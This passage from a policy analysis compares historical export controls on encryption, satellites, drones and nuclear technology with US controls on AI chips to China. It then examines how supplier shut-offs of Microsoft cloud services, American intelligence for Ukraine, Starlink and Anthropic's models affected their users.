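Determined criminals could use a foreign program, while careless ones used whatever came with their computer. The controls probably mostly affected people who never thought about encryption, most of them harmless. Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), which opposed export controls, called them the most powerful obstacle to the spread of encryption, which implies that they did slow it down. Schneier later co-wrote a survey that found 546 foreign encryption products. The Intercept's *New Survey Suggests U.S. Encryption Ban Would Just Send Market Overseas* (2016) quotes his prediction that if Washington required back doors in American products, criminals would switch to foreign ones, and the people most affected would be innocent users who didn't know about the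 alternatives.

The controls also created a security risk. To sell abroad, companies had built deliberately weak encryption into their software, and much of it remained long after the rules changed. In 2015, researchers demonstrated two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that could force many websites and browsers to use this export-grade encryption and then break it.

The US government lifted most of its restrictions on encryption exports in January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) explains that the government kept a technical review before sale and the ability to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armies and "nations of concern". It no longer tried to keep the technology from the public, but still checked sales to a much smaller group of buyers.

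### Satellites: a few capable rivals

During the 1990s, American companies launched commercial satellites on Chinese rockets. After the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, each of these exports needed a presidential waiver, and the U.S. House of Representatives counted 13 waivers in its investigation of technology transfers to China. When launches failed, two American manufacturers helped Chinese engineers work out why. Improvements to rockets can also improve missiles, so Congress moved commercial satellites back to the munitions list from March 1999. This placed them under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which also cover the parts inside a foreign satellite.

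European companies already built satellites similar in quality to American ones. The French manufacturer Alcatel, whose satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, designed an "ITAR-free" line without controlled American parts. This let customers launch on Chinese rockets, which some did from the mid-2000s.

By most industry counts, American companies made well over half of the world's commercial satellites by value before 1999 and less than half in much of the following decade. It is disputed how much of this decline the export controls caused. The telecommunications crash cut demand in the same years, and European manufacturers were improving anyway. Customers also ordered only about 20 large communications satellites a year, so a single contract could move a company's share by about five percentage points. Exporters' complaints about delays and paperwork are credible,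 but they aren't evidence of how many of the lost orders would have gone to Europe regardless.

The American controls on satellite exports were meant to stop American engineers from improving Chinese rockets, and launching a French satellite didn't require their help. The controls may therefore have cut off one source of know-how even though China could still launch foreign satellites. China kept improving its rockets and began selling its own satellites, but nobody knows how much faster it would have progressed with continued American help. In 2012 the Defense and State Departments concluded that most commercial communications satellites no longer needed munitions controls. Congress soon allowed those controls to be lifted but kept the ban on exports to China.

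Thales Alenia abandoned its ITAR-free satellite line in 2013, after it emerged that an American supplier had misclassified some components and that the satellites had contained controlled parts all along. A foreign product can look like a full replacement and still depend on the country that imposed the control.

### Armed drones: a supplier outside the agreement

Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement among supplier governments, promise a strong presumption against exporting any missile or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. A second GAO report titled *Export Controls* (1988) noted that the Commerce Department's account of the new controls focused on the participating countries and left out other countries with sophisticated missile technology that might undermine the controls.

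China, the most important alternative supplier of large armed drones, never joined the Missile Technology Control Regime. The United States sold armed Reapers to Britain and a few other close allies but turned down Jordan and the United Arab Emirates. Both bought Chinese drones instead, as did Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Turkey belonged to the regime, but its Bayraktar TB2 carries far less than 500 kilograms, so the strictest rule did not apply. Turkish sales grew quickly after the TB2's success in Libya and in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh.

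The Chinese drones were not as good as the American Reaper. Jordan put its own up for sale in 2019, only a few years after buying them. But the cheaper Chinese drones were an adequate substitute for a government that wanted to strike insurgents with no air defences.

*Who's Prone to Drone?* (2022), by Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann, found that non-democracies became more likely than democracies to acquire armed drones after China entered the export market. American refusals to sell had thus done little to keep such weapons from the governments Washington was most reluctant to arm. Some buyers used them in ways the refusals might have been meant to prevent. A BBC investigation concluded that a Chinese-made drone operated by the United Arab Emirates killed 26 unarmed cadets at a military academy in Tripoli in January 2020.

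This is better evidence about danger than the satellite case because it concerns strikes rather than sales. But it doesn't show what would have happened if the United States had supplied the drone. The Emirates might have carried out the same attack, or Washington might have used its control over training and spare parts to restrain them. American manufacturers stressed the loss of influence as well as orders, and in July 2020 the government began interpreting the rules for slower drones less strictly. By then, buyers had other suppliers, and the new policy could not give Washington influence over drones that China had already delivered.

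### Nuclear technology: suppliers that agreed

India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Seven supplier governments, including the Soviet Union, responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under American pressure, South Korea gave up a French plutonium extraction plant in 1976, and France withdrew from a contract to supply a similar plant to Pakistan in 1978.

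No ordinary company could replace these suppliers, and a buyer couldn't easily do without them, because making material for a bomb takes a large plant, special metals, precision machinery and years of practice. In *Frustration and Delay* (2019), the political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch argues that supplier controls slowed weapons programmes even when they did not stop them. Governments that were refused had to search for another supplier or learn to make the equipment themselves, and either could take years.

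Pakistan turned to enriching uranium in centrifuges, using designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from a European company, and bought parts through front companies. It also had help from China, which did not join the Nuclear Suppliers Group until 2004. Pakistan could probably build a bomb by the late 1980s, and it tested several in 1998. The controls made the programme slower and harder but did not end it.

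They also helped create a new supplier, Khan's network, which went on to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. This is a clear case of displaced risk, but a black market has limits. Libya bought equipment from the network for years and still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003.

In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), Eliza Gheorghe argues that few states have nuclear weapons partly because of how the supply of nuclear technology is structured. When suppliers compete freely, buyers can play them off against each other and demand more sensitive technology. Great powers can prevent this by restraining their own exporters and pressing others to do the same, but Gheorghe expects them to do it less well as rivalry among them grows. The United States and the Soviet Union succeeded for much of the Cold War because neither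 wanted more countries to have the bomb.

Supply controls were not the only cause of delay in nuclear weapons programmes. South Korea depended on American troops, many governments had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and some lost interest in the bomb for domestic reasons. The evidence that controls caused delay is still stronger than in the other three cases, because historians can trace individual programmes' failed attempts to get equipment. Exporters also lost valuable contracts, but few people judge the policy by its effect on trade, because delaying a bomb matters far more than losing a reactor sale.

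### Why some controls bought years

| | Suppliers outside the control | What a buyer needed after the refusal | Effect on danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Companies in dozens of countries | One good program | Probably small for determined users, with weaker security for everyone else |
| Satellites | A few European manufacturers, later China | A new contract | Uncertain, though one route for rocket know-how closed |
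| Armed drones | China, plus Turkey for smaller drones | A new contract and some training | No clear fall |
| Nuclear technology | Very few, mostly secret | A plant, materials and years of practice | Delay, with some risk displaced to new buyers |

Whether controls worked depended on suppliers' motives as well as their number. Few countries could sell a large armed drone in 2015, but China's willingness to do so was enough to defeat the American refusals. In the nuclear case, it helped that the main rivals all feared the spread of nuclear weapons. China had no comparable reason to keep drones from Jordan, and it gained customers by selling them.

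As with Russia's chips, it also mattered whether the buyer needed repeated supplies. A nuclear programme needs thousands of parts over many years, while an encryption program takes one download. The 1991 National Academies panel drew a related contrast between the Soviet Union, a single buyer that needed high technology from a small group of countries, and chemical weapons, for which many countries could obtain much simpler materials. The panel warned that controls suited to the Soviet Union might fail against chemical weapons and impose unreasonable burdens.

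AI models resemble both kinds of technology. Training a frontier model is more like building an enrichment plant, because it takes scarce chips, skilled staff and repeated effort. Controls on AI chips are meant to exploit that difficulty. Once an open model is finished, its weights are more like an encryption program. A government therefore has its best chance of delaying a capability while the few developers able to produce it are still working on it.

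## Have controls on AI chips kept foreign models behind?

A developer needs many AI chips to train a substitute for a withheld model, and more to serve it to customers. A country that can limit a rival's chips might therefore delay the substitute, or keep the rival from serving more than a few people. The United States has tried to do this to China since October 2022. Chinese developers are clearly short of computing power, but on the British government's tests of hacking ability, their best open-weight models trail American ones by less than they did in 2025.

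### Training a substitute and serving it

Training a frontier model requires tens of thousands of chips. Answering each user request also requires chips, so a developer with too few has to choose between serving current customers and training its next model.

Moonshot ran short of chips three days after it released Kimi K3 in July 2026. It stopped selling new subscriptions and reserved its chips for existing subscribers (Liu and Zhang, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions after 48-hour requested visit surge*, 2026). In October it released Kimi K3.1 Pro and charged developers about a third less per token, but some subscribers complained that a few complex tasks nearly used up their allowance. In one developer's test, the old subscription bought almost twice as much use as the new one (Huxiu, *KIMI之殇*, 2026). In November DeepSeek's free users reported new daily limits, which some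 reached in under two hours (Yicai Global, *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power*, 2026).

These shortages restrict a Chinese company's own service much more than they restrict its open-weight models. For the first eleven days, only Moonshot could offer Kimi K3, so Moonshot's lack of chips limited every user of the model. Once Moonshot published the weights, a hosting company in Europe or America could run the model on Nvidia chips that it was free to buy. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, their shortage of chips would limit foreign users again.

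### From banned chips to rented data centres

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describe the early rules, which American officials have revised almost every year:

| Date | American rule | Response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts the Nvidia A100 and other advanced chips | Nvidia designs the A800 and H800, which exchange data with other chips more slowly |
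| October 2023 | Restricts the A800 and H800 too | Nvidia designs the H20, with about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Smuggling increases |
| July 2025 | Lifts the H20 restriction | Beijing restricts H20 imports |
| January 2026 | Allows H200 sales case by case | Beijing lets in small batches |
| November 2026 | Restricts chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Suppliers reportedly halt some shipments |

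The early controls were weak. The A800 and H800 computed about as fast as the chips they replaced, and Chinese customers bought almost 240,000 of them in a year. They then bought about 1.5 million H20s. The H20 was poor for training, but its fast memory arguably made it better than the H100 at running trained models. Until April 2025, the rules did little to stop Chinese companies from serving the models they had.

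The January 2026 rule let Nvidia apply to sell China the H200, a more powerful chip, though not its newest. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) caps exports of a chip to China at half the number shipped to American customers. IFP (2026), an American think tank, estimated that this could allow exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make that year.

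In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a very small quantity of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent got their first deliveries in August, but had to keep outside the mainland most of the chips the US had licensed them to buy (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, but about 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing, wary of depending on American technology, had not approved large imports (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, reprinted from Reuters). Beijing's import restrictions therefore contributed to China's chip shortage in late 2026.

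Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries, usually without breaking American rules. The November rule aims to stop this by requiring a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals a little over 570 of the fastest chips that the January rule could allow into China. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Officials also think traders in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil are likely to divert chips, so sales to those countries now need licences too, unless the buyer is American-owned.

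The rule also deleted an export classification for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. The US government tightened controls on chips while dropping a classification it could have used to control models.

### How short of computing power is China?

At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20%. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that speakers described American computing infrastructure as ten to a hundred times larger than China's. Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai, warned that the gap might be widening because American companies had many models they hadn't released. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview three months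 later was consistent with his warning, although by August Z.ai had nearly matched the model's ability to build exploits.

An analyst cited in Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) thought the speakers were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia chips, which would give them a reason to sound gloomy. Companies' actions since then are better evidence. Moonshot turned away paying customers, and by October sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times its price a year earlier. Growing demand explains part of this. By Huxiu's figures, Chinese use of AI models, measured in tokens, almost quadrupled in the six months to June 2026.

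Estimates of chip output support the developers' account. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make about 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also only about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's. Huawei's output is equivalent to about 880,000 "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same arithmetic, while Nvidia's is equivalent to 23 million. Huawei therefore produces less than 4% as much computing power, and the real difference is probably larger because its software is less mature. Even so, the H200s waiting in Hong Kong would add about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's whole output for the year.

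China's share of the world's computing power depends on what one counts:

- About 10% of AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.
- Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, a falling share, by the count in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which leaves out smuggled chips.
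- Chinese companies could use about 14%, by ChinaTalk's estimate, which includes smuggled chips and those they rent abroad.

There is less evidence that the shortage has delayed particular models. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips and returning to Nvidia's. Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (November 2026) observed that Chinese developers were improving their models more slowly and seeking growth from applications and other software built around them. But Moonshot had released K3.1 Pro only fourteen weeks after K3, and Z.ai had turned GLM-5.2 into a much better hacking model in two months. The best-equipped Chinese developers may be running fewer experiments than they would like, but they have kept releasing competitive models.

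### Smuggled and rented chips

ChinaTalk tried to count every chip available to Chinese companies and arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents:

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |

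More than half of the total came from smuggling and renting. A second ChinaTalk analyst also got about 2.8 million by estimating how much computing China's AI services would need, but ChinaTalk acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

Epoch AI gives a higher estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One of the two methods it combines starts from indictments and news reports, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted from lawful supply chains. Two cases account for most of these. Prosecutors accuse employees of the server manufacturer Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and about 50,000 chips appear to be missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company. Epoch AI lowers the alleged total to account for allegations that may be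 false, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling.

Estimates of the total number of smuggled chips depend heavily on the share that investigators catch, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%. If investigators had confirmed 200,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 2 million at a 10% detection rate and 250,000 at 80%.

The other method multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells. It builds on work by CNAS, an American think tank, which found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. CNAS (2025) describes the sellers' stock figures as patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk also started from the CNAS estimate, so the agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems.

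Customs records provide a more independent check, using the same mirror statistics that exposed rerouting to Russia. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that at least $11 billion of AI chips reached China through such routes in 2026. It infers this from the servers' average price of $350,000 to $450,000, far above that of ordinary servers. However, the records don't show which shipments had licences, and the customs category includes servers without AI chips.

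Rented chips may matter more than smuggled ones. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. That objection is weak if all the chips are in one building in Malaysia, since they need to exchange data quickly with each other, not with Beijing. American officials evidently worry about training too. The November rule's stated aim, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips.

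The rule already seems to be having some effect. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. But they say Chinese companies can still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

### Did the controls fail, or did they buy time?

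Critics of the controls point out that foreign models' lag in hacking narrowed while the controls were in force. They also argue that scarcity led Chinese developers to do more with fewer chips and gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* associates tighter controls with faster growth in Chinese chip production and says the shortage probably encouraged many of Chinese developers' published efficiency methods. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expects to earn $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has collapsed.

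Huawei's sales show that it has replaced Nvidia for some customers, but China may still have far fewer chips than it would have had without the controls. IFP argues that Huawei's problem is production, since it can't meet the demand it already has. If so, letting Nvidia sell more chips in China would add to the country's supply without taking much business from Huawei. American companies can also use published efficiency methods, and they have many more chips to use them on.

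The argument about self-reliance is more persuasive over a longer period. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-speed memory to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as Chinese memory manufacturers expand. Controls may have encouraged that expansion. But Beijing kept out 600,000 chips that Washington was willing to sell, so ending the controls now would probably not end China's drive for self-reliance, though China might not have pushed as hard without four years of controls.

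Supporters of the controls say the gap would have closed faster without them. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. It also claims that Huawei could increase production a hundredfold by 2027 and still not reach half of Nvidia's output. That seems inconsistent with Epoch AI's figures, which imply that a hundredfold increase would give Huawei almost four times Nvidia's 2026 output.

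Supporters and critics of the controls can both explain a shrinking gap between American and Chinese models. If the lag fell from eight months to five and a half, it might have fallen to three without controls, or it might have been five and a half anyway. We can't observe how China would have done if it could have bought all the chips it wanted, and other things changed at the same time. Chinese developers copied from American models, American companies bought far more chips, and developers in both countries found better training methods. Chips that China bought legally in 2023 were still useful in 2025, so even a strict rule would have taken time to work.

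A rough calculation suggests that a very large difference in chips can produce a fairly small difference in time. Suppose bigger budgets, faster chips and better methods together multiply the effective computing power behind the best models by ten each year. A developer with a tenth of the leaders' effective computing power would then be a year behind, and halving that power would add only about 3.6 months. The growth rate is an assumption, and real developers can also catch up by copying.

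The November rule offers a better test of chip controls than the earlier rules because it could cut off rented chips, which some Chinese developers use much more than others. Researchers could compare developers that lose rented chips with those that mostly use chips in China. If the first group's models fall behind on private tests over the next year, after allowing for copying, the controls probably matter. Both sides could also publish forecasts of the lag now, so that neither can explain away the result later.

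Researchers would need data that cloud companies don't publish. ChinaTalk asked the four large American providers how much of their computing power served Chinese companies, and none would say. A rule requiring providers to identify their Chinese customers to the government would make chip smuggling and renting easier to measure.

### Why chips are easier to deny than finished models

Making advanced AI chips takes equipment and parts from very few suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's processors, and three companies, two of them South Korean, dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Export controls keep ASML's best machines from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, so SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors as TSMC in the same area. Epoch AI doesn't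 expect China to make comparable machines until after 2030.

Memory is currently Huawei's biggest constraint. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, but Chinese companies can supply enough high-bandwidth memory for only about 240,000 of them. Half of the 1.5 million use slower memory, and most of the rest depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled.

Such controls can fail to keep foreign parts out of Chinese chips. When researchers took apart Huawei's best chip of 2025, they found South Korean memory and a processor made by TSMC. But each new chip uses up more of these parts, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of this memory that year, its output would reach only about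 11%. The controls also depend on cooperation from other supplier countries, whose manufacturers gained sales when the United States acted alone.

A finished open-weight model has no such chokepoint, and a developer doesn't need most of a country's chips to train one. Epoch AI's central estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is comparable to the entire stock held by xAI, a leading American developer. Those chips are spread among many buyers, so no one Chinese company could use them all. But chip controls can keep nine-tenths of the world's AI chips out of China and still leave one company with enough to train an adequate substitute.

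Chip controls are therefore better at limiting how many companies can train frontier models, and how many customers those companies can serve from their own data centres, than at stopping anyone from publishing a good model. The November rule may slow work on a successor to GLM-5.3, but it doesn't affect GLM-5.3 itself.

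## What happens when a supplier shuts off a system already in use?

Chip controls mostly stop customers from getting something new, while a remote shut-off, or kill switch, takes away a system they already rely on. A hospital that never had an AI model still has its old way of working, but one that has used a model for two years may have retrained its staff and let the old method lapse. After a shut-off, its losses are usually worst in the first days and shrink as it finds a replacement.

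Shutting off one customer can lead many others to pay for a replacement they can switch to quickly. In an invented example, a shut-off would cost a company $1 million on the first day, and the daily loss would fall steadily to zero over 90 days as it switched to another system. It would lose about $45 million in total. With a tested replacement that it could bring in over two days, it would lose about $1 million. If the company puts the chance of a shut-off at 5% a year, the replacement is worth up to $2.2 million a year. If it sees a supplier cut off another customer and raises its estimate to 20%, the replacement is worth up to $8.8 million a year.

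### Israel's Unit 8200 moved its data first

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's equivalent of the NSA, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services on 25 September. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had checked its own business records without reading the unit's files. He credited the Guardian with information that Microsoft could not get because of its privacy commitments to customers.

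Unit 8200 had probably moved the recordings by then. According to Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint from the Guardian, the unit moved as much as 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first report, and planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, recounts that Israeli military officials said they had backed everything up and lost no operational capability, though they had good reason to say so whether or not it was true. Ynet's *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* said there was no easy alternative and that changing provider could take months. Both accounts may be right, since copying files takes less time than rebuilding the tools that analyse them.

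Microsoft still sells software, cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli defence ministry, according to the company's June 2026 *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. But Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May that defence units had, by some estimates, moved much of their cloud computing to Amazon and Google. Microsoft achieved its stated aim of ending its own part in the surveillance, but it is unknown whether Israel now records fewer calls by Palestinians.

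Israel had prepared for such a dispute with other suppliers. Its 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon forbids them from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if Israel breaks their terms of service, according to leaked documents described in The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*. The Israel Democracy Institute argues that the contract gives Israel only an illusion of control, because American companies still run the servers. The leaked clause partly addresses that worry if the companies try to enforce their own policies, but it would help much less if the US government ordered a shut-off.

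### Ukraine lost American intelligence for a week

On 5 March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine to push it into negotiations with Russia. An American intelligence agency also suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images that the US government had bought (Haworth, Pshemyskiy and colleagues, *Russia conducts another massive aerial attack on Ukraine overnight*, 2025). Soldiers told Euromaidan Press that battlefield software built around these images had become unusable (*Ukrainian military operations hampered as US cuts critical intelligence sharing*, 2025).

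Ukraine could replace only part of what it had lost. It still had its own drones, intercepted radio traffic and help from other countries. But the United States has nearly 250 military satellites, compared with about 50 for its NATO allies, by the Kyiv Independent's count. In late February, before the pause, the French company Safran.AI signed an agreement to supply software for analysing French satellite images, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, March 8, 2025* (2025).

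Accounts of the damage conflict. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), officials and officers told Time that the pause had helped Russian forces advance and had hurt Ukraine most in Kursk, the Russian region it partly occupied. The Kyiv Independent found that the Ukrainian military reported little effect at the front, though experts expected worse effects in cities. Russia retook about 110 square miles of Kursk between Trump's quarrel with President Zelensky in the Oval Office and the talks in Jeddah on 11 March, according to Washington Examiner's *Did the US intel and military support pause lead to Russia’s Kursk*. That period began five days before the pause, so the figure includes ground that Ukraine might have lost anyway.

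The political effect is easier to see. In Jeddah, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and Washington agreed to restore intelligence and military aid immediately. Kyiv Independent's *US resumes sharing intelligence with Ukraine, Gabbard confirms* reported the next day that intelligence sharing had resumed. Washington had also frozen military aid, so Ukraine's acceptance can't be attributed to the intelligence pause alone. Still, Ukraine had no adequate substitute for American intelligence and knew what it had to do to get it back. The fighting continued because Russia did not accept the full ceasefire.

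### Starlink, for and against Ukraine

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, stayed on during that week. In 2022 Musk had refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. Ukraine had no service there, so this was a refusal to supply rather than a shut-off. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during the autumn 2022 counteroffensive. By that account, troops suddenly lost communications and an attempt to encircle a Russian position stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Ukraine retook the city of Kherson that November, so if the shut-off happened, it delayed the advance in that area but did not stop it.

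In February 2026 SpaceX used the same power against Russia. Russian units had been using smuggled Starlink terminals, some of them to guide drones. SpaceX and the Ukrainian government introduced a list of approved terminals, and the rest stopped working inside Ukraine. This was a rare case of a shut-off that disconnected an attacker but not the defender. Ukrainian officials and Russian military bloggers both described serious disruption to Russian communications, and Russia had no satellite network of similar quality to use instead. How much the disruption changed the fighting is uncertain.

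### The Pentagon had other suppliers

In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the customer ordered the cutoff. The military was already using Anthropic's Claude on its classified networks. When Dario Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February 2026, he offered to help the Pentagon move smoothly to another supplier. The next day, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. Musk's xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

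The Pentagon therefore found another supplier almost immediately, but replacing the system was harder, and Trump allowed up to six months for it. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military used Claude in strikes on Iran within hours of his order.

Anthropic's refusal kept its contract terms intact, but the Pentagon still had access to a frontier model. OpenAI said that its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons while allowing all lawful uses, so those limits may depend on how the government reads the law. Outsiders can't tell whether the military has used any company's model for the purposes Anthropic objected to. RUSI reported that Trump said after the G7 summit in June that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, but it doubted that the truce would last.

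Government lawyers had argued in court that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. An Anthropic executive answered that the company had no such access once the model was running on the government's systems. Whoever was right, Washington saw a risk in depending on one supplier, and on 5 June a presidential memorandum told national-security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their own systems. America's allies drew the same lesson a week later. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a University of Surrey paper, notes that the memorandum matches its own advice to countries that depend on American AI.

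### Where the switches are

A **hosted model**, which customers use over the internet, is the easiest kind for its developer to shut off. Buying access through a cloud company doesn't protect customers from a shutdown. In June, customers of the large cloud platforms lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, because the order applied to Anthropic itself.

Closing a **cloud account** has a broader effect because it takes away storage and computing power, so an open-weight model running there stops too. The customer can restart it elsewhere if it has kept a copy and can find enough chips. Many users of open-weight models face this risk. In a survey of start-up founders cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, nearly half of responding companies ran most of their AI work on open-weight models, but largely on American hosting services or their own hardware.

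Some American legislators want AI chips to include an off switch, or at least a location tracker. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. One method is to time a chip's reply to a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds of the request must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem nearer. A fast reply can therefore confirm that a chip is roughly where it should be, but a slow one is only grounds for suspicion. A disabling feature would go further and let somebody stop the chip from working.

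Nvidia objects to building kill switches into its chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that a hidden control would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit, and would damage trust in American technology. He rejected the comparison with a phone's remote-wipe function, which the owner controls. Nvidia would also lose sales if buyers feared a switch, and Chinese regulators had summoned the company days earlier over alleged back doors in its H20 chip. The security argument is still sound, because anyone who stole the means to disable chips could stop many data centres at once. The argument applies less to location checks, and Nvidia has itself developed optional software that can estimate where a customer's chips are.

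None of these switches can disable downloaded weights, because users can run them on their own machines without connecting to the developer. If the developer supplied software that checked for permission, the user could remove the check or run the weights with other software. A disabling feature could stop a particular chip, but the owner could copy the weights to a machine that lacks the feature.

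Developers keep some legal power over downloaded models. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). This requirement might restrain a listed cloud company, but a criminal would ignore it.

### What governments and buyers did after June 2026

The American cut-off alarmed allied governments. President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Canada's government had got access to Mythos only in the month of the cut-off. Rieger (2026) reported in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* that Aidan Gomez, a founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the cut-off a "massive wake-up call". Cohere competes with American developers, so Gomez stood to gain from the alarm.

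Many of the plans that commentators connect with the June cut-off were already under way. RUSI names the European Commission's Technological Sovereignty Package and a British industry group, including BAE Systems and Thales UK, that intends to build a "fully sovereign" model. Neither can have begun in the few days after the order, though the cut-off may have won them political support.

The same is true of national models built on Chinese weights. Singapore's national programme had already turned to Alibaba's Qwen. Sharma says Southeast Asia's main regional models deliberately mix American and Chinese bases so that neither country becomes indispensable. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Downloading the weights would have removed one form of dependence, but Malaysia would still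 have needed foreign chips.

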